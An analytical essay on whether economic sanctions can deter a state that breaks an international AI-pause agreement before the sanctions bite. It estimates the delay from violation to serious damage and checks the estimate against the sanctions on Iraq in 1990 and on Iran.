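# Slow Sanctions and Fast AI: Judging Whether Economic Penalties Can Deter a Violator in Time

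## Why a violator of an AI agreement might ignore sanctions

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance or technology that a state or coalition imposes to change what another state does, or to limit what it can do. They range from a ban on selling one kind of machine to an embargo, which stops nearly all trade. Governments have long used them against invasions and nuclear programmes, and people drafting international limits on AI now propose them too. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a halt to dangerous advances in AI that would leave today's safe uses alone. (Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work.) MIRI describes enforcement that would start with sanctions,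 escalate to cyber operations against the forbidden project, and then move to seizing or disabling its hardware.

No such agreement is in force. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, wrote in June that there was little sign of one between the United States and China. By September, worry about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for an upcoming meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

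Suppose a large state breaks a pause on AI development, and the other parties threaten a full embargo. The state's leaders expect to have decisive AI within two years of restarting. In the first year of an embargo, importers would run down their stockpiles and the central bank would spend its reserves. Traders would then find routes through third countries. The damage would be greatest in the fourth year, when the reserves had run out and factories were short of parts. The leaders would expect to have their AI well before then, so they might decide to endure the embargo.

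The case is invented, but neither the agreement nor the two-year forecast is far-fetched. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a pause between the United States and China. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the plan has the two countries strike a deal in 2029, stop AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume it in 2040, while inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, gave the end of 2028 as his median date for the full automation of AI research in an interview published in summer 2026 (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Automated research falls short of decisive AI, but a government that shared his view would not find a two-year forecast strange.

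The violator is the state that breaks the agreement, and the senders are the states that impose sanctions. The sanctions delay is the time from the start of the violation until sanctions impose serious costs. The threshold is the level of AI capability that the violator believes would be decisive. The expected arrival is the time, also counted from the start of the violation, that the violator thinks it needs to reach the threshold. In the example, the sanctions delay is three years or more and the expected arrival is two years.

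### Threatening sanctions and imposing them

Deterrence means persuading a state not to start something by threatening a penalty that outweighs the gain. If the threat succeeds, the sender never has to carry it out. Coercion by imposed sanctions begins later, when the target has already started and the restrictions are in place. The sender then offers to lift them if the target stops.

Imposed sanctions can work slowly when the conduct they punish goes on for decades, because there is still something to stop when the economic damage arrives. The threat of sanctions depends on what leaders expect before they act. Economic damage four years away can influence their decision now, provided they think they will still be exposed to it. Similarly, a prison sentence usually begins long after the robbery, but it still deters people from robbing because they expect to be around to serve it. It would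 be less likely to deter a robber who thought the money would put him beyond the reach of any court.

A third use of sanctions is to threaten a state into beginning something. Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that the United States should be ready to pressure China into a mutual deal on the pace of AI by threatening to throttle trade. They also think China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Timing matters here too, since a government that expects to win the AI race soon has little reason to sign.

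All three uses depend on private companies. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* cites William Norris, a specialist in economic and national security, for the point that firms conduct trade and states change their incentives. For an embargo to take effect after a government signs it, thousands of firms have to give up profitable business, and some will look for a way around it.

### The argument in premises

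Set out in full, the case against relying on sanctions runs as follows.

1. Sanctions impose serious costs only after a delay.
2. The violator expects to reach the threshold before that delay is over.
3. It values the threshold above the costs it will pay on the way.
4. Reaching the threshold ends the penalties, or makes them bearable.
5. So the threat of sanctions does not deter it.

People who make this argument usually give the first three premises and leave out the fourth, which is needed because finishing the AI before the sanctions do their worst damage doesn't spare the violator that damage. Suppose the violator has its AI at the end of the second year, and the AI is very useful but doesn't make anyone else's opposition irrelevant. The senders keep the embargo going, factories still go idle in the fourth year, and the violator suffers the full losses. A government that foresaw this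 would have to weigh the value of the AI against all its losses, early and late, and would gain little from having finished first. If premise 4 is true, the same government can ignore any losses after the second year.

The violator's beliefs matter in every premise, even premise 1, which reads like a plain statement about economics. A government that expects its banks to collapse within six months may hold back even if its economists are too pessimistic, while one that overestimates its reserves may go ahead and suffer a disaster. The senders can therefore fail to deter a violator even when their own estimates of the timing are all correct.

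A violator may ignore sanctions for reasons unrelated to timing, such as doubt that the senders will ever impose them. Refuting a premise of the timing argument therefore does not show that the threat works.

### Who has made the argument

Even some people who want to use sanctions say plainly that a violator might ignore them. In 2025 a group of researchers proposed a binding agreement among middle powers, countries that cannot compete for superintelligence themselves, to keep anyone from building it, including superpowers. Its penalties would go as far as complete economic isolation. The group conceded that even this may fail to dissuade superpowers once they think superintelligence is within reach, because they may accept "staggering temporary costs" for a chance at total victory.

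Calling the costs "temporary" in that concession assumes premise 4, because the costs are temporary only if success ends them. The passage contains no separate argument that it would. The word "chance" makes premise 3 more demanding than it first appears. The violator is certain to bear the costs but has only some probability of getting the prize, so it has to value the prize highly enough to outweigh the risk of failing.

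The group concluded that it was best to act early, because diplomatic and economic pressure might be enough to persuade superpowers to join before they become confident. Once they are confident, the group expected to need harsher measures, and its draft would let members treat the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat that justifies self-defence.

A reader raised the same worry in the comments, arguing that if American or Chinese leaders believe superintelligence is two to five years away, they will accept enormous economic losses for a chance at a decisive lead. A co-author called this reasonable and said it was why the draft included the right of self-defence. The co-author also thought a coalition was unlikely to form fast enough to avoid ever needing its penalties. In worse scenarios, the co-author added, the harsher economic measures could still slow the superpowers' AI programmes,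 and middle powers could use that time to pursue military deterrence seriously.

Neither part of that reply defends sanctions as a deterrent. Self-defence relies on armed force. Slowing the programme is a real use of sanctions, but it delays the expected arrival (premise 2) without making the violator less willing to accept the penalties. Only some sanctions can cause such a delay. Cutting off chips or the machines that make them might, and MIRI argues that a state without large numbers of advanced chips could not finish training leading models in a reasonable time. An embargo on cars would do very little. A violator that already owns the chips has a head start, which is a serious weakness in this approach because MIRI expects the members of its own proposed agreement to hold most of the world's AI hardware.

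The same reader doubted that the coalition would hold, because the United States could pressure its members one at a time and make early defection attractive. The author agreed that the first version had not addressed this and suggested very heavy penalties for leaving. If the reader is right, premise 1 is stronger, because an embargo that loses members takes longer to hurt the violator and may never hurt it much.

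MIRI argues, without tying the point to sanctions, that a state may "dash for the finish line" if it believes it can reach superintelligence before others can stop it. Other states would then probably try sabotage, but those that doubted it would work and had the hardware might abandon the agreement and race too. So if the threat of sanctions fails to deter one violator, the whole agreement can collapse. The states imposing sanctions may also have little time to act. In Gan's illustrative model, a country six months behind a paused leader would need 12 months to catch up if it started when the pause began, but under six months if it started two years later, because the stock of computing power keeps growing while capability stands still. Getting decisively ahead of the leader would take longer.

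MIRI also offers North Korea and Iran as good examples of how the world can deal with states that break common rules to pursue dangerous technology. The North Korean case is awkward evidence for deterrence, because the heavy sanctions came in response to a weapons programme that went ahead. But it does show why premise 4 needs its own defence, since the sanctions stayed after North Korea got the bomb.

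### What would make AI decisive

The claim that AI would be different depends on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to overcome the resistance of all others. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* takes the term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and treats two later phrases as equivalent: "robust military superiority", from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and "decisive economic and military advantage", from the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use a stricter definition, which requires that the state can get its way in every domain of power and keep that position indefinitely.

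The difference between having unbeatable weapons and having an economy transformed by AI may matter for sanctions, though it doesn't for most purposes. A state with unbeatable weapons and an ordinary economy would still need foreign parts, and would have to frighten others into selling them. If AI had transformed its economy, losing trade might not hurt it.

There is also no fixed level of AI capability at which a violator gains supremacy. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that supremacy depends on the gap in capability between rivals, so reaching superintelligence a week early would not by itself be enough. The threshold therefore depends on how large a lead the violator believes it needs. A pause makes that lead look easier to gain, because the other parties have stopped advancing, at least until they discover the violation.

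Premise 3 rests on how much some people think is at stake. *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development*, an earlier paper by the group behind the middle-power proposal, centrally claims that once the best AI also produces the fastest improvements in AI, the leader's advantage can only grow until it is decisive. *The Three Filters*, a later essay by Amadori, one of that paper's authors, argues that if an adversary gets superintelligence first, the state is finished and might as well have lost all its major cities. A government that believes this would consider a few years of recession minor by comparison.

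But much of this is fear of a rival who is racing, and a working pause removes a good part of that fear. The attraction of winning remains, as does the suspicion that somebody else is cheating. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if superintelligence would confer decisive military power, the belief that makes racing attractive also makes it extremely dangerous, because racing would invite a great-power war and loss of control over the system itself. A leader who considered these risks would value winning less, perhaps much less, but leaders may not think through what their beliefs imply.

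Patell and Guest come closest to supplying the missing argument for premise 4, although they write about broken promises, not embargoes. States hold one another to account because they expect to keep dealing with one another. A state with a decisive advantage might outgrow that system, dominate it, or care less how others treat it, which would end the penalties. Patell and Guest also note that if AI brought enormous economic growth, sums that look very large today could come to look trivial, which would make penalties bearable. But they think it far from clear that a decisive advantage is possible. Even against a state that had one, other countries might keep some leverage. Forethought, a research organisation, urges middle powers to build factories, robots, batteries and semiconductors because these are highly complementary to powerful AI, and a country that owns them has something to withhold.

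One way to judge how much confidence the whole argument deserves is to estimate the probability of each premise and multiply. Delaney does this for a related question, whether China would forcibly prevent the United States from building superintelligence alone, and gives three premises about 70%, 60% and 60%, for a result of roughly 25%. Four premises at 80% each would give about 41%, which is a good deal weaker than the argument sounds when stated quickly. Simple multiplication probably understates the probability here, however, because a leader who is convinced that AI will be decisive is likely to accept premises 3 and 4 together.

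Someone who has to judge a particular threat needs answers to these questions, in this order:

1. How long after the violation begins would the sanctions do serious damage, allowing for the time the senders need to detect it and agree on a response?
2. How long does the violator think it needs to reach the threshold, whatever the senders think?
3. If it got there, would the penalties end, shrink or carry on, and what does the violator expect?
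4. Given its chance of success, the costs before arrival and the costs that would remain afterwards, does the violator do better by breaking the agreement or by keeping it?
5. If breaking it looks better, which economic penalties would act sooner, or slow the programme itself?
6. Which terms, written into the agreement beforehand, would give those penalties time to work?

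## Estimating how long sanctions take to hurt

Estimating the sanctions delay first requires deciding which costs count as serious. A 3% fall in national income might alarm a government facing an election but barely trouble one that expects decisive AI. It helps to choose a figure, such as a 5% fall in income per head, and then estimate when the violator would expect to lose that much. The violator may expect some sanctions never to cause a loss that large.

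### The stages of the delay

Seven things have to happen between the start of a violation and a change in the violator's policy. Other states detect the violation, agree who is responsible, decide to punish it and put the measures into law. The violator's stockpiles then run down, its economy shrinks, and its leaders change course. The sanctions delay runs from the start of the violation to the economic loss. The further time leaders take to change course matters when the senders want to stop a violation already under way, since a government can suffer serious losses for years without changing its mind.

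Sanctions datasets can't be used to estimate how long detection takes, because their records begin later, at the first official threat or when the measures start. The estimate has to come from the agreement's inspection arrangements: how often inspectors visit, how much computing power a state could hide between visits, and how long analysts need to recognise a violation. If the violator openly withdraws from the agreement, detection takes no time.

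Governments can take longer than expected to agree on who is responsible. They might all know that a few thousand chips are missing but disagree about whether the state or a company took them, and whether anyone has used them for forbidden work. The violator has a strong incentive to prolong that dispute.

The senders then have to decide whether to impose sanctions. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), which covers 174 cases from 1914 to 2000, concludes that ambitious goals usually require several states to act together, and that such cooperation takes time to arrange and often never comes, though the UN embargo on Iraq in 1990 came quickly. *Why do sanctions need time to work?* (van Bergeijk and van Marrewijk, 1995) explains that the UN Security Council must determine that there is a threat to peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression before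 it can order sanctions. This route is closed if the violator is the United States or China, because both hold a veto.

Putting the measures into law takes more time. Van Bergeijk and van Marrewijk cite work showing that in Europe, sanctions take quite a while to gain legal force after the decision to impose them. They add that this advance warning gives the target a reason to stockpile. A state planning to break an AI agreement needs no warning, since it chooses when to break it and can stockpile beforehand.

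Stocks of fuel, spare parts and foreign currency delay the damage from an embargo on goods. They offer much less protection against a frozen bank account, which hurts the owner on the first day. The length of this stage therefore depends on which sanctions the senders choose.

### Adding the stages up

An analyst can give each stage a short, a likely and a long estimate. The figures below are invented for the case of a large state that secretly breaks a pause on AI development and then faces a broad embargo. The first four rows are guesses of the kind an analyst would have to make. The last two are set so that together they roughly fit the evidence that most of the average damage to economic growth comes in the first two years of sanctions.

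| Stage (months) | Short | Likely | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the violation | 1 | 6 | 18 |
| Agreeing who is responsible | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Deciding on sanctions | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| Putting them into law | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Stocks running down | 1 | 6 | 18 |
| Economic loss becoming serious | 3 | 9 | 24 |
| Total | 7 | 27 | 82 |

The six stages take about 39 months on average if each follows a triangular distribution, in which the probability rises in a straight line from the short estimate to the likely one and then falls in a straight line to the long one. The average for each stage is the sum of its three estimates divided by three. Adding only the likely estimates, in the middle column, gives 27 months, which is too low because every stage can overrun by much more than it can finish early.

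The totals of the outer columns, 7 and 82 months, are too far apart to be useful, since every stage would have to go as well or as badly as possible to reach them. If the stages vary independently, the total falls between about 29 and 48 months eight times out of ten. But they probably don't, because a well-hidden violation is both slow to detect and easy to deny, and a coalition that spends a year arguing gives the violator another year to stockpile. If all six stages moved together, the eight-in-ten range would widen to about 19 to 62 months. The right range is somewhere between these two in width.

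Some stages overlap. For example, lawyers can draft measures while ministers are still negotiating, and foreign investors may leave at the first rumour of sanctions. When two stages overlap, the analyst should count the time until the later one finishes instead of adding their durations.

The more important correction is for the possibility that some stages never end, since the sum assumes they all do. If there is a 75% chance that the senders ever agree on heavy sanctions, and an 80% chance that those sanctions do serious damage, then the chance that serious damage ever happens is only 60%. The estimate should include that figure alongside the 39 months.

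To judge deterrence, an analyst should fill in the same table the way the violator would. The violator knows how big its stocks are and how well it has hidden the project, and it may have a much lower opinion of the coalition than the coalition has of itself.

### How quickly the economic damage comes

The embargo imagined in the opening section did its worst damage in the fourth year. Real sanctions have usually done theirs sooner.

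Measuring this is difficult because governments tend to sanction countries that are already in trouble. A civil war would hurt a country's economy with or without sanctions, but a simple comparison with peaceful countries would count the war's damage as an effect of the sanctions. *The Economic Effects of International Sanctions* (Gutmann, Neuenkirch and Neumeier, 2020) instead compares sanctioned countries with countries that the United States, the European Union or the United Nations had only threatened, on the assumption that these are in similar kinds of trouble. The data cover 158 countries from 1960 to 2016, with 1,176 country-years under sanctions and 747 under threat alone.

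The estimates come from an event study, which measures a separate effect for each year before, during and after the sanctions. Growth in GDP per head was 1.3 percentage points lower in the first year and 1.5 points lower in the second, which left income per head about 2.8% lower. In related estimates from the same data, a major armed conflict reduced growth by a little over 2 points a year. Foreign direct investment fell faster than income, by 37% in the first year and 47% in the second. The sanctioned economies were not declining before the sanctions began, which makes it more likely that the sanctions caused the fall.

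After the second year the average effect on growth was no longer clear, but income did not recover, even in the three years after the senders lifted the sanctions. So income falls early and stays lower. Suppose a country loses 1.3% of its income in the first year and 2.8% in every later year. By the end of the second year it has lost about 4% of one year's income, and by the end of the fifth about 12.5%. Two thirds of the five-year loss is still to come when income stops falling, and a violator with two years to go would be considering whether it will have to bear that part.

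The comparison group is reasonable but imperfect. The study understates the effect of sanctions if threats themselves do some damage, and overstates it if senders carry out their threats mainly against countries in worse shape. Other comparison groups have similar problems. FREE Policy Briefs' *The Effects of Sanctions* (2022) discusses using countries that escaped sanctions because of a veto, but notes that such countries may be larger and have more powerful allies.

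*The Impact of UN and US Economic Sanctions on GDP Growth* (Neuenkirch and Neumeier, 2015), an earlier study by two of the same researchers, found far more lasting harm in a sample of 68 countries between 1976 and 2012. UN sanctions cut annual growth in GDP per head by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points on average, and the effects lasted ten years. If growth fell by that much in each of the ten years, GDP per head would end up roughly 20 to 30% lower than without sanctions. Comprehensive UN embargoes cut annual growth by more than 5 points, while US sanctions cut it by only 0.5 to 0.9 points, over seven years.

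Part of the gap comes from the kind of sanctions in each sample. Gutmann and colleagues averaged over everything from embargoes to narrow financial measures, and they attribute some of the difference to having more data from after the Cold War, when senders increasingly used targeted sanctions. The gap matters a great deal for estimating the sanctions delay. If a 5% fall in income per head counts as serious damage, a country losing 2.3 to 3.5 points a year would pass that mark in the second or third year, while the average country in the later study would never reach it.

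*Do Sanctions Affect Growth?*, by Kwon, Syropoulos and Yotov, finds smaller effects still. It measures a sender's aggressiveness by the number of sanctions that sender imposes in a given year. An aggressive sender will punish more countries whatever is happening in any one of them, so this measure helps separate the effect of sanctions from the effect of wars and coups. The paper finds that each additional sanction lowers income per head by 0.39% in the same year, and that ordinary estimates exaggerate the harm. According to FREE Policy Briefs, an earlier version found that the effect disappeared in the long run.

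The Global Sanctions Data Base, which now lists 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023, has made newer estimates possible. *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (2025) weights each sender by its share of GDP, so sanctions from large economies count for more. A one-unit rise in this measure is associated with about 8% lower income per head by the third year. After controlling for the general state of diplomatic relations, the estimate falls to between 5 and 6% and is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Bad relations and sanctions occur together, so it is hard to tell which of them deters business.

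For trade, by contrast, newer methods give considerably larger estimates than older ones. Kwon, Nagengast and colleagues, in *From Imposition to Lifting*, found that sanctions cut trade between sender and target by 58%. A target can lose more than half its trade with a sender and still lose little income, because it can find other buyers and suppliers. A large fall in bilateral trade soon after an embargo begins is therefore weak evidence that the violator is suffering.

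### Why compliance comes late or never

Even if most of the fall in income happens within two years, governments tend to take longer to give in. Hufbauer and colleagues count a case as a success when the sender got a good part of what it wanted and sanctions contributed substantially to the result. About a third of cases met this test. Successful episodes lasted 4.4 years on average and failures 8.4. (Hufbauer's 2014 essay *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed* gives 8.5 for the failures.) Van Bergeijk and van Marrewijk report that in an earlier edition of the data, more than half the successes took two years or more.

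The closest category to an AI violation is probably what Hufbauer and colleagues call impairing military potential, which includes attempts to stop nuclear weapons programmes as well as sanctions in major wars. Successful cases in this category averaged 6.2 years and failed ones 11.7.

The findings on damage and on compliance cover different stages of a sanctions episode, which is why they appear to conflict. Economists measure the fall in income, while the length of a successful episode also includes the time the government holds out afterwards. Hufbauer's essay stresses that even severe economic pain does not reliably produce political concessions, and that autocrats can shift the pain onto people with no power.

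There is also a reason why a government might hold out at first and give in later, although its economy has had time to adapt. Van Bergeijk and van Marrewijk built a model of it. In their model a complete embargo causes a permanent loss, P, because the country can no longer gain from trade, and a temporary loss, D, because its factories and workers are in the wrong industries for an economy that has to supply itself. The temporary part shrinks as people and machines move. After t periods the loss is

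P + δᵗD, where δ is between 0 and 1.

With a permanent loss of 3% of income, a temporary loss of 6% and δ equal to one half, the country loses 9% at first, 6% one period later and 4.5% after two periods, with the loss approaching 3% after that. If these losses were all that mattered, a country that refused to comply on the first day would never comply, because its loss from refusing would keep shrinking.

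In the model, the target complies late because it is unsure whether the sender will impose sanctions in the next period. It starts with an estimate of the probability and raises it each time the sender follows through. If the estimate rises fast enough to outpace the target's adjustment, the loss it expects from defiance grows even as the actual damage shrinks, and it eventually yields. A sufficient condition for this is that the loss the target cannot avoid by adjusting (P under a complete embargo) exceeds its gain from the forbidden conduct.

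One limit of the model is that it predicts the loss will shrink as the country adjusts, whereas Gutmann and colleagues found no recovery. But it still shows why AI is a hard case. A violator that values the threshold above any possible loss of trade does not meet the sufficient condition. Even a violator that could be persuaded may have too little time to learn that the senders are serious.

Averages based only on sanctions that have ended make recent sanctions look shorter than they are. *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) reports that ended sanctions from the 1950s lasted more than 13 years on average, while those from the 2010s lasted 2.7 years. The 2010s average leaves out the sanctions still in place, which are the long ones and whose final length is not yet known. Of the sanctions that began in the 2020s, 95% were still running. Across the whole period, many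 sanctions end quickly and a few go on for decades, so hardly any last close to the average length.

### Short episodes and successful ones

The gap between 4.4 and 8.4 years has encouraged people to think that speed makes sanctions succeed, and a recent review appears to confirm it. *A Meta-Analysis of Determinants of Success and Failure of Economic Sanctions* (Demena and van Bergeijk, 2025) combined 334 estimates from 37 studies, 15 of which dealt with duration. It concludes that shorter sanctions are more likely to succeed, and that sanctions should therefore be swift and unexpected.

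The link is weak even on their own figures. The average estimate in the studies was −0.44, but after correcting for differences between studies and for the tendency to publish striking results, they put it at −0.012. If that is the usual coefficient on years in a logit model (a standard way to estimate the odds of a yes-or-no outcome), each extra year lowers the odds of success by about 1.2%. A sanction with a 34% chance of success would still have about a 31% chance after ten more years. Also, 84% of the estimates on duration come from versions of Hufbauer's dataset, so the 15 studies amount to much less than 15 independent tests.

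The bigger problem is that easy cases end early. Suppose senders sanction 100 countries. Fifty are friendly, with a 50% chance each of complying in any year, and fifty are determined, with a 5% chance each. These chances don't change over time. In the first year, about 27 or 28 countries comply. By the fifth year, nearly all the friendly countries have already complied, and only 8% of those still under sanctions do so that year. Anyone looking only at the totals would see the success rate fall over time and might advise senders to hurry, although hurrying would have made no difference.

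Real cases show this kind of sorting. In Hufbauer and colleagues' data, episodes between former allies lasted four years on average, compared with more than eight where relations had been worse. Episodes averaged over 13 years when another major power helped the target, and under six when none did. Hufbauer and colleagues note that causation runs in both directions, since long episodes attract helpers, who then make the episodes longer. Gutmann and colleagues found that the economic damage in the first two years came mainly from sanctions that went on to last at least three. This evidence is limited because few sanctions ended sooner, but those that did had not succeeded by hurting more.

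Duration is also the wrong measure here, because it runs from the start of an episode to its end and doesn't show how quickly the senders imposed their measures. An embargo imposed overnight can last thirty years. Van Bergeijk himself had noted with van Marrewijk, thirty years earlier, that duration depends partly on how the episode is going, which makes it a poor candidate for a cause.

Swift sanctions may still be a good idea. Hufbauer and colleagues recommend imposing severe sanctions at once because gradual pressure gives the target time to find new suppliers and rally its public. This argument is sensible, and it is stronger than usual for a violator with only two years to go. But it has to rest on reasoning about how targets adjust, because the statistics on duration can't establish it.

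### Using the averages without misusing them

The most common mistake is to treat the length of a sanctions episode as the time sanctions take to hurt. The growth studies suggest that a violator's income may start to fall in less than a year, even though successful sanctions last 4.4 years. Episodes also last longer or shorter for reasons unrelated to economic harm. *International Sanctions Termination, 1990–2018*, which introduces a dataset on how sanctions end, finds that they last longer when the sender changes its goals and end sooner when it has spelled out what the target must do. The recorded lengths are also rough. Hufbauer and colleagues round to the nearest year with a minimum of one, and van Bergeijk and van Marrewijk cite a finding that rounding in an earlier edition made nearly a tenth of the episodes look at least four times as long as they were.

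Another mistake is to apply the averages to the United States or China. In Hufbauer and colleagues' cases, the sender's economy was typically about 105 times the size of the target's. They found that relative size made little difference to success, even when the sender's economy was no more than ten times as large. But we can't extend that finding to a violator when the rest of the world's combined economy is only a few times larger than its own.

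A very large economy can make more of what it needs at home, which slows the damage. It can also hurt the senders. Felbermayr and colleagues report that sanctions usually do senders little harm, partly because senders are bigger than their targets and can choose which sanctions to impose. Neither advantage would help much against China, so the decision to impose sanctions would probably take longer too.

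However, an embargo could hurt a superpower sooner than the averages imply, because most modern sanctions are mild. Complete trade bans covered about 3% of country pairs in the early 1990s and have covered less than 0.1% since 2003, and around 80% of the sanctions in force in 2023 did not directly restrict trade. A true embargo on a major trading nation would be much harsher than the measures behind the 2.8% average, but no dataset contains enough such cases to estimate how much harsher. On balance, the delay for a superpower is likely to be longer than the averages imply, but the estimated range should include both much shorter and much longer delays.

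The last mistake is to start counting too late. Hufbauer and colleagues count from the first official threat or event, and the growth studies count from the year the sanctions take effect, but the time that matters here starts when the violator breaks the agreement. In the invented table, the four stages before any sanction is in force take about 18 months on average. Damage that comes in the first two years of sanctions would then be complete about three and a half years after the violation began. A state that expected decisive AI in two years would be under sanctions for only the last six months of that period.

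## Checking the estimate against Iraq, Iran and Russia

Three episodes help show whether the stages of the delay fall roughly where the invented table puts them, which averages across many countries can't do. They help because in each one somebody was working against a deadline. The coalition facing Iraq in 1990 couldn't keep its army in the desert indefinitely. Governments negotiating with Iran wanted enough warning to stop it if it rushed to build a nuclear bomb. Russia's leaders had prepared for sanctions before 2022 and seem to have expected a short war.

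### Iraq: quick damage and no withdrawal

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and four days later the UN Security Council banned nearly all trade with it. The offence and the offender were obvious, and the four stages that average about 18 months in the invented table took less than a week.

On 5 December William Webster, the director of the CIA, told the House Armed Services Committee (1990) that the embargo had stopped more than 90% of Iraq's imports and exports and was costing it about $1.5 billion a month in foreign exchange. Many factories had largely shut down. The open-market price of a 50-kilogram bag of sugar had risen from $32 in August to $580 in November. Webster expected Iraq to have nearly used up the foreign currency it could still access by spring. By summer, he expected, almost certainly only its energy industry and some military factories would still be running. The damage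 would therefore have peaked about eight to twelve months after the invasion.

The embargo on Iraq was far harsher than ordinary sanctions. Gary Hufbauer told reporters that it might eventually halve Iraq's economy, whereas successful embargoes had cost their targets 2 or 3% on average (*Iraq Embargo Debated*, Los Angeles Times, 1991).

The sanctions did very little damage to the army occupying Kuwait. Its equipment wore slowly because the army was mostly stationary, and Webster thought it could stay close to its existing readiness for up to nine months. Saddam Hussein apparently believed he could outlast the coalition, and Webster saw no sign that the hardship was making him reconsider. Iraqis had recently endured much heavier suffering during eight years of war with Iran, without significant public disturbance.

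Nobody gave Congress a firm forecast of how long the embargo would need to work. In late November two former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked the administration to allow a year or more, according to a chronology in GulfLINK (1996), a US Defense Department archive. One of them, Admiral William Crowe, argued that avoiding a war would be worth the wait even if sanctions took 12 to 18 months instead of six. Representative Bill Dickinson reported that other witnesses generally expected sanctions alone to fail, but thought that sanctions combined with diplomacy and a credible military threat had some chance of working, though they might take a year or longer. Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, was more pessimistic about sanctions, telling senators that Saddam "can ride them out" (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. Can’t Rely on Iraq Sanctions, Cheney Says*).

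The senders stopped waiting partly because of their own troop build-up. On 8 November President Bush announced that he would nearly double the American force in the Gulf so that it could attack as well as defend. The Washington Institute, a research organisation, pointed out that this left much less time for sanctions. The United States had too few spare troops to relieve so large a force, so some would have to go home by the following summer, which would look like a retreat. When senators pressed General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, he said the force could perhaps stay for a year.

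Cheney also told the Senate, in testimony recorded on GulfLINK, that delay would do more harm to the world economy, let Iraq strengthen its defences and put the coalition at risk. *The Military Option* (Aspin, 1991) recounts that on 29 November the Security Council authorised force if Iraq had not left Kuwait by 15 January. The bombing began on 16 January. In his *Address to the Nation Announcing Allied Military Action in the Persian Gulf*, Bush (1991) said that sanctions had been tried for well over five months and "showed no signs of accomplishing their objective".

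Five months is less than half the time that Crowe had asked for, so we can't know from this episode whether the embargo would have worked in 18 months. Senator Sam Nunn had told Cheney that if the country went to war, it would never know. The episode does show that near-total isolation can wreck an economy within months without changing the government's policy.

The Iraq case also shows how hard it is to agree that sanctions have failed. In January the administration concluded from the CIA's findings that waiting was pointless, while Nunn concluded from the same findings that the embargo was working. *Hit It with Your Best Shot* (Kilcrease, 2026), a study of 20 cases of American economic pressure, recommends that governments decide in advance what would count as failure. This matters more against an AI violator, because governments that spend six months arguing over whether to give up on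 sanctions may lose the time in which anything else would work.

### Iraq's hurry to build a bomb

In mid-August 1990, days after the embargo began, Iraq's leaders ordered scientists to extract the highly enriched uranium from the country's reactor fuel and build a nuclear weapon within six months. The coalition knew almost nothing about this effort. Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, reconstructed it from inspectors' reports, Iraqi documents and interviews.

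Iraq's plan to build a bomb is the closest parallel in these three episodes to an AI violator under embargo. The plan would have produced a bomb in about February 1991, shortly before the CIA expected Iraq's foreign currency to run out. The embargo did little to hinder it because Iraq already had the uranium, just as a violator of an AI agreement might already have the chips.

Inspectors did not detect Iraq's crash programme to build a bomb. In late November 1990 they reported that Iraq had not turned the fuel into a weapon. Iraq meant to divert the fuel after that inspection and reveal a finished bomb by April, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. Outsiders learned of the programme only after the minister in charge of it, Saddam's son-in-law, defected in August 1995.

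But the six-month plan was much too optimistic, and if Saddam was relying on it, he was misjudging how soon he could have a bomb. The project was already several months behind when the bombing stopped the work in January, and Albright judges that Iraq would have been unlikely to have a device before the summer or the end of 1991. The project would have taken ten to sixteen months in total, and a warhead small enough for a missile would have taken considerably longer.

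We can't say that the embargo caused the race. Iraq had planned since 1988 to have a weapon by the summer of 1991, and American troops were arriving next door in August 1990. A bomb might have discouraged an invasion, but it's hard to see how it would have reopened Iraq's ports.

The sanctions lasted until 2003. Drezner, in *How not to sanction*, describes the later years as an odd failure. Sanctions had helped end Iraq's weapons programmes during the 1990s by blocking imports of materials and equipment, but Saddam wanted his neighbours to think the programmes were still running, so he never visibly complied. The length of the sanctions therefore does not show how long the programmes took to stop.

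### Iran: a deal after the oil money fell

The early stages took years in Iran's case. An exile group exposed the secret enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, and the Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006. The measures that hurt most came five years later. On 31 December 2011 the United States enacted a law to punish foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank. The European Union agreed on an oil embargo in January 2012 and brought it fully into force in July. Between those dates, SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments, cut off many of Iran's banks.

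Financial sanctions hurt Iran's economy more than its officials had expected. Drezner writes that they had scoffed at such sanctions because they thought three decades of American pressure had made the economy immune. Oil export revenue fell by half between 2010 and 2012. Between the end of 2011 and October 2012, the worst point of the currency crisis, the rial lost more than half its free-market value. In June 2013 voters elected Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to seek relief through negotiation. Iran signed an interim deal that November, about 23 months after the American banking law, and the final deal in July 2015, three and a half years after the law.

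Drezner concludes that economic pressure contributed directly to the deal. The senders had also lowered their demands. Security Council resolutions had required Iran to suspend all enrichment, but the deal let it continue some. If the senders had insisted on a full suspension, a deal might have taken much longer, or the sanctions might now be considered a failure.

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions. They again did crippling economic damage, but according to Drezner, Iran made no observable concessions this time, partly because the American demands were neither clear nor consistent. Both campaigns had the same target and main sender, and both did severe economic harm, so the speed of the harm can't explain why only the first ended in a deal.

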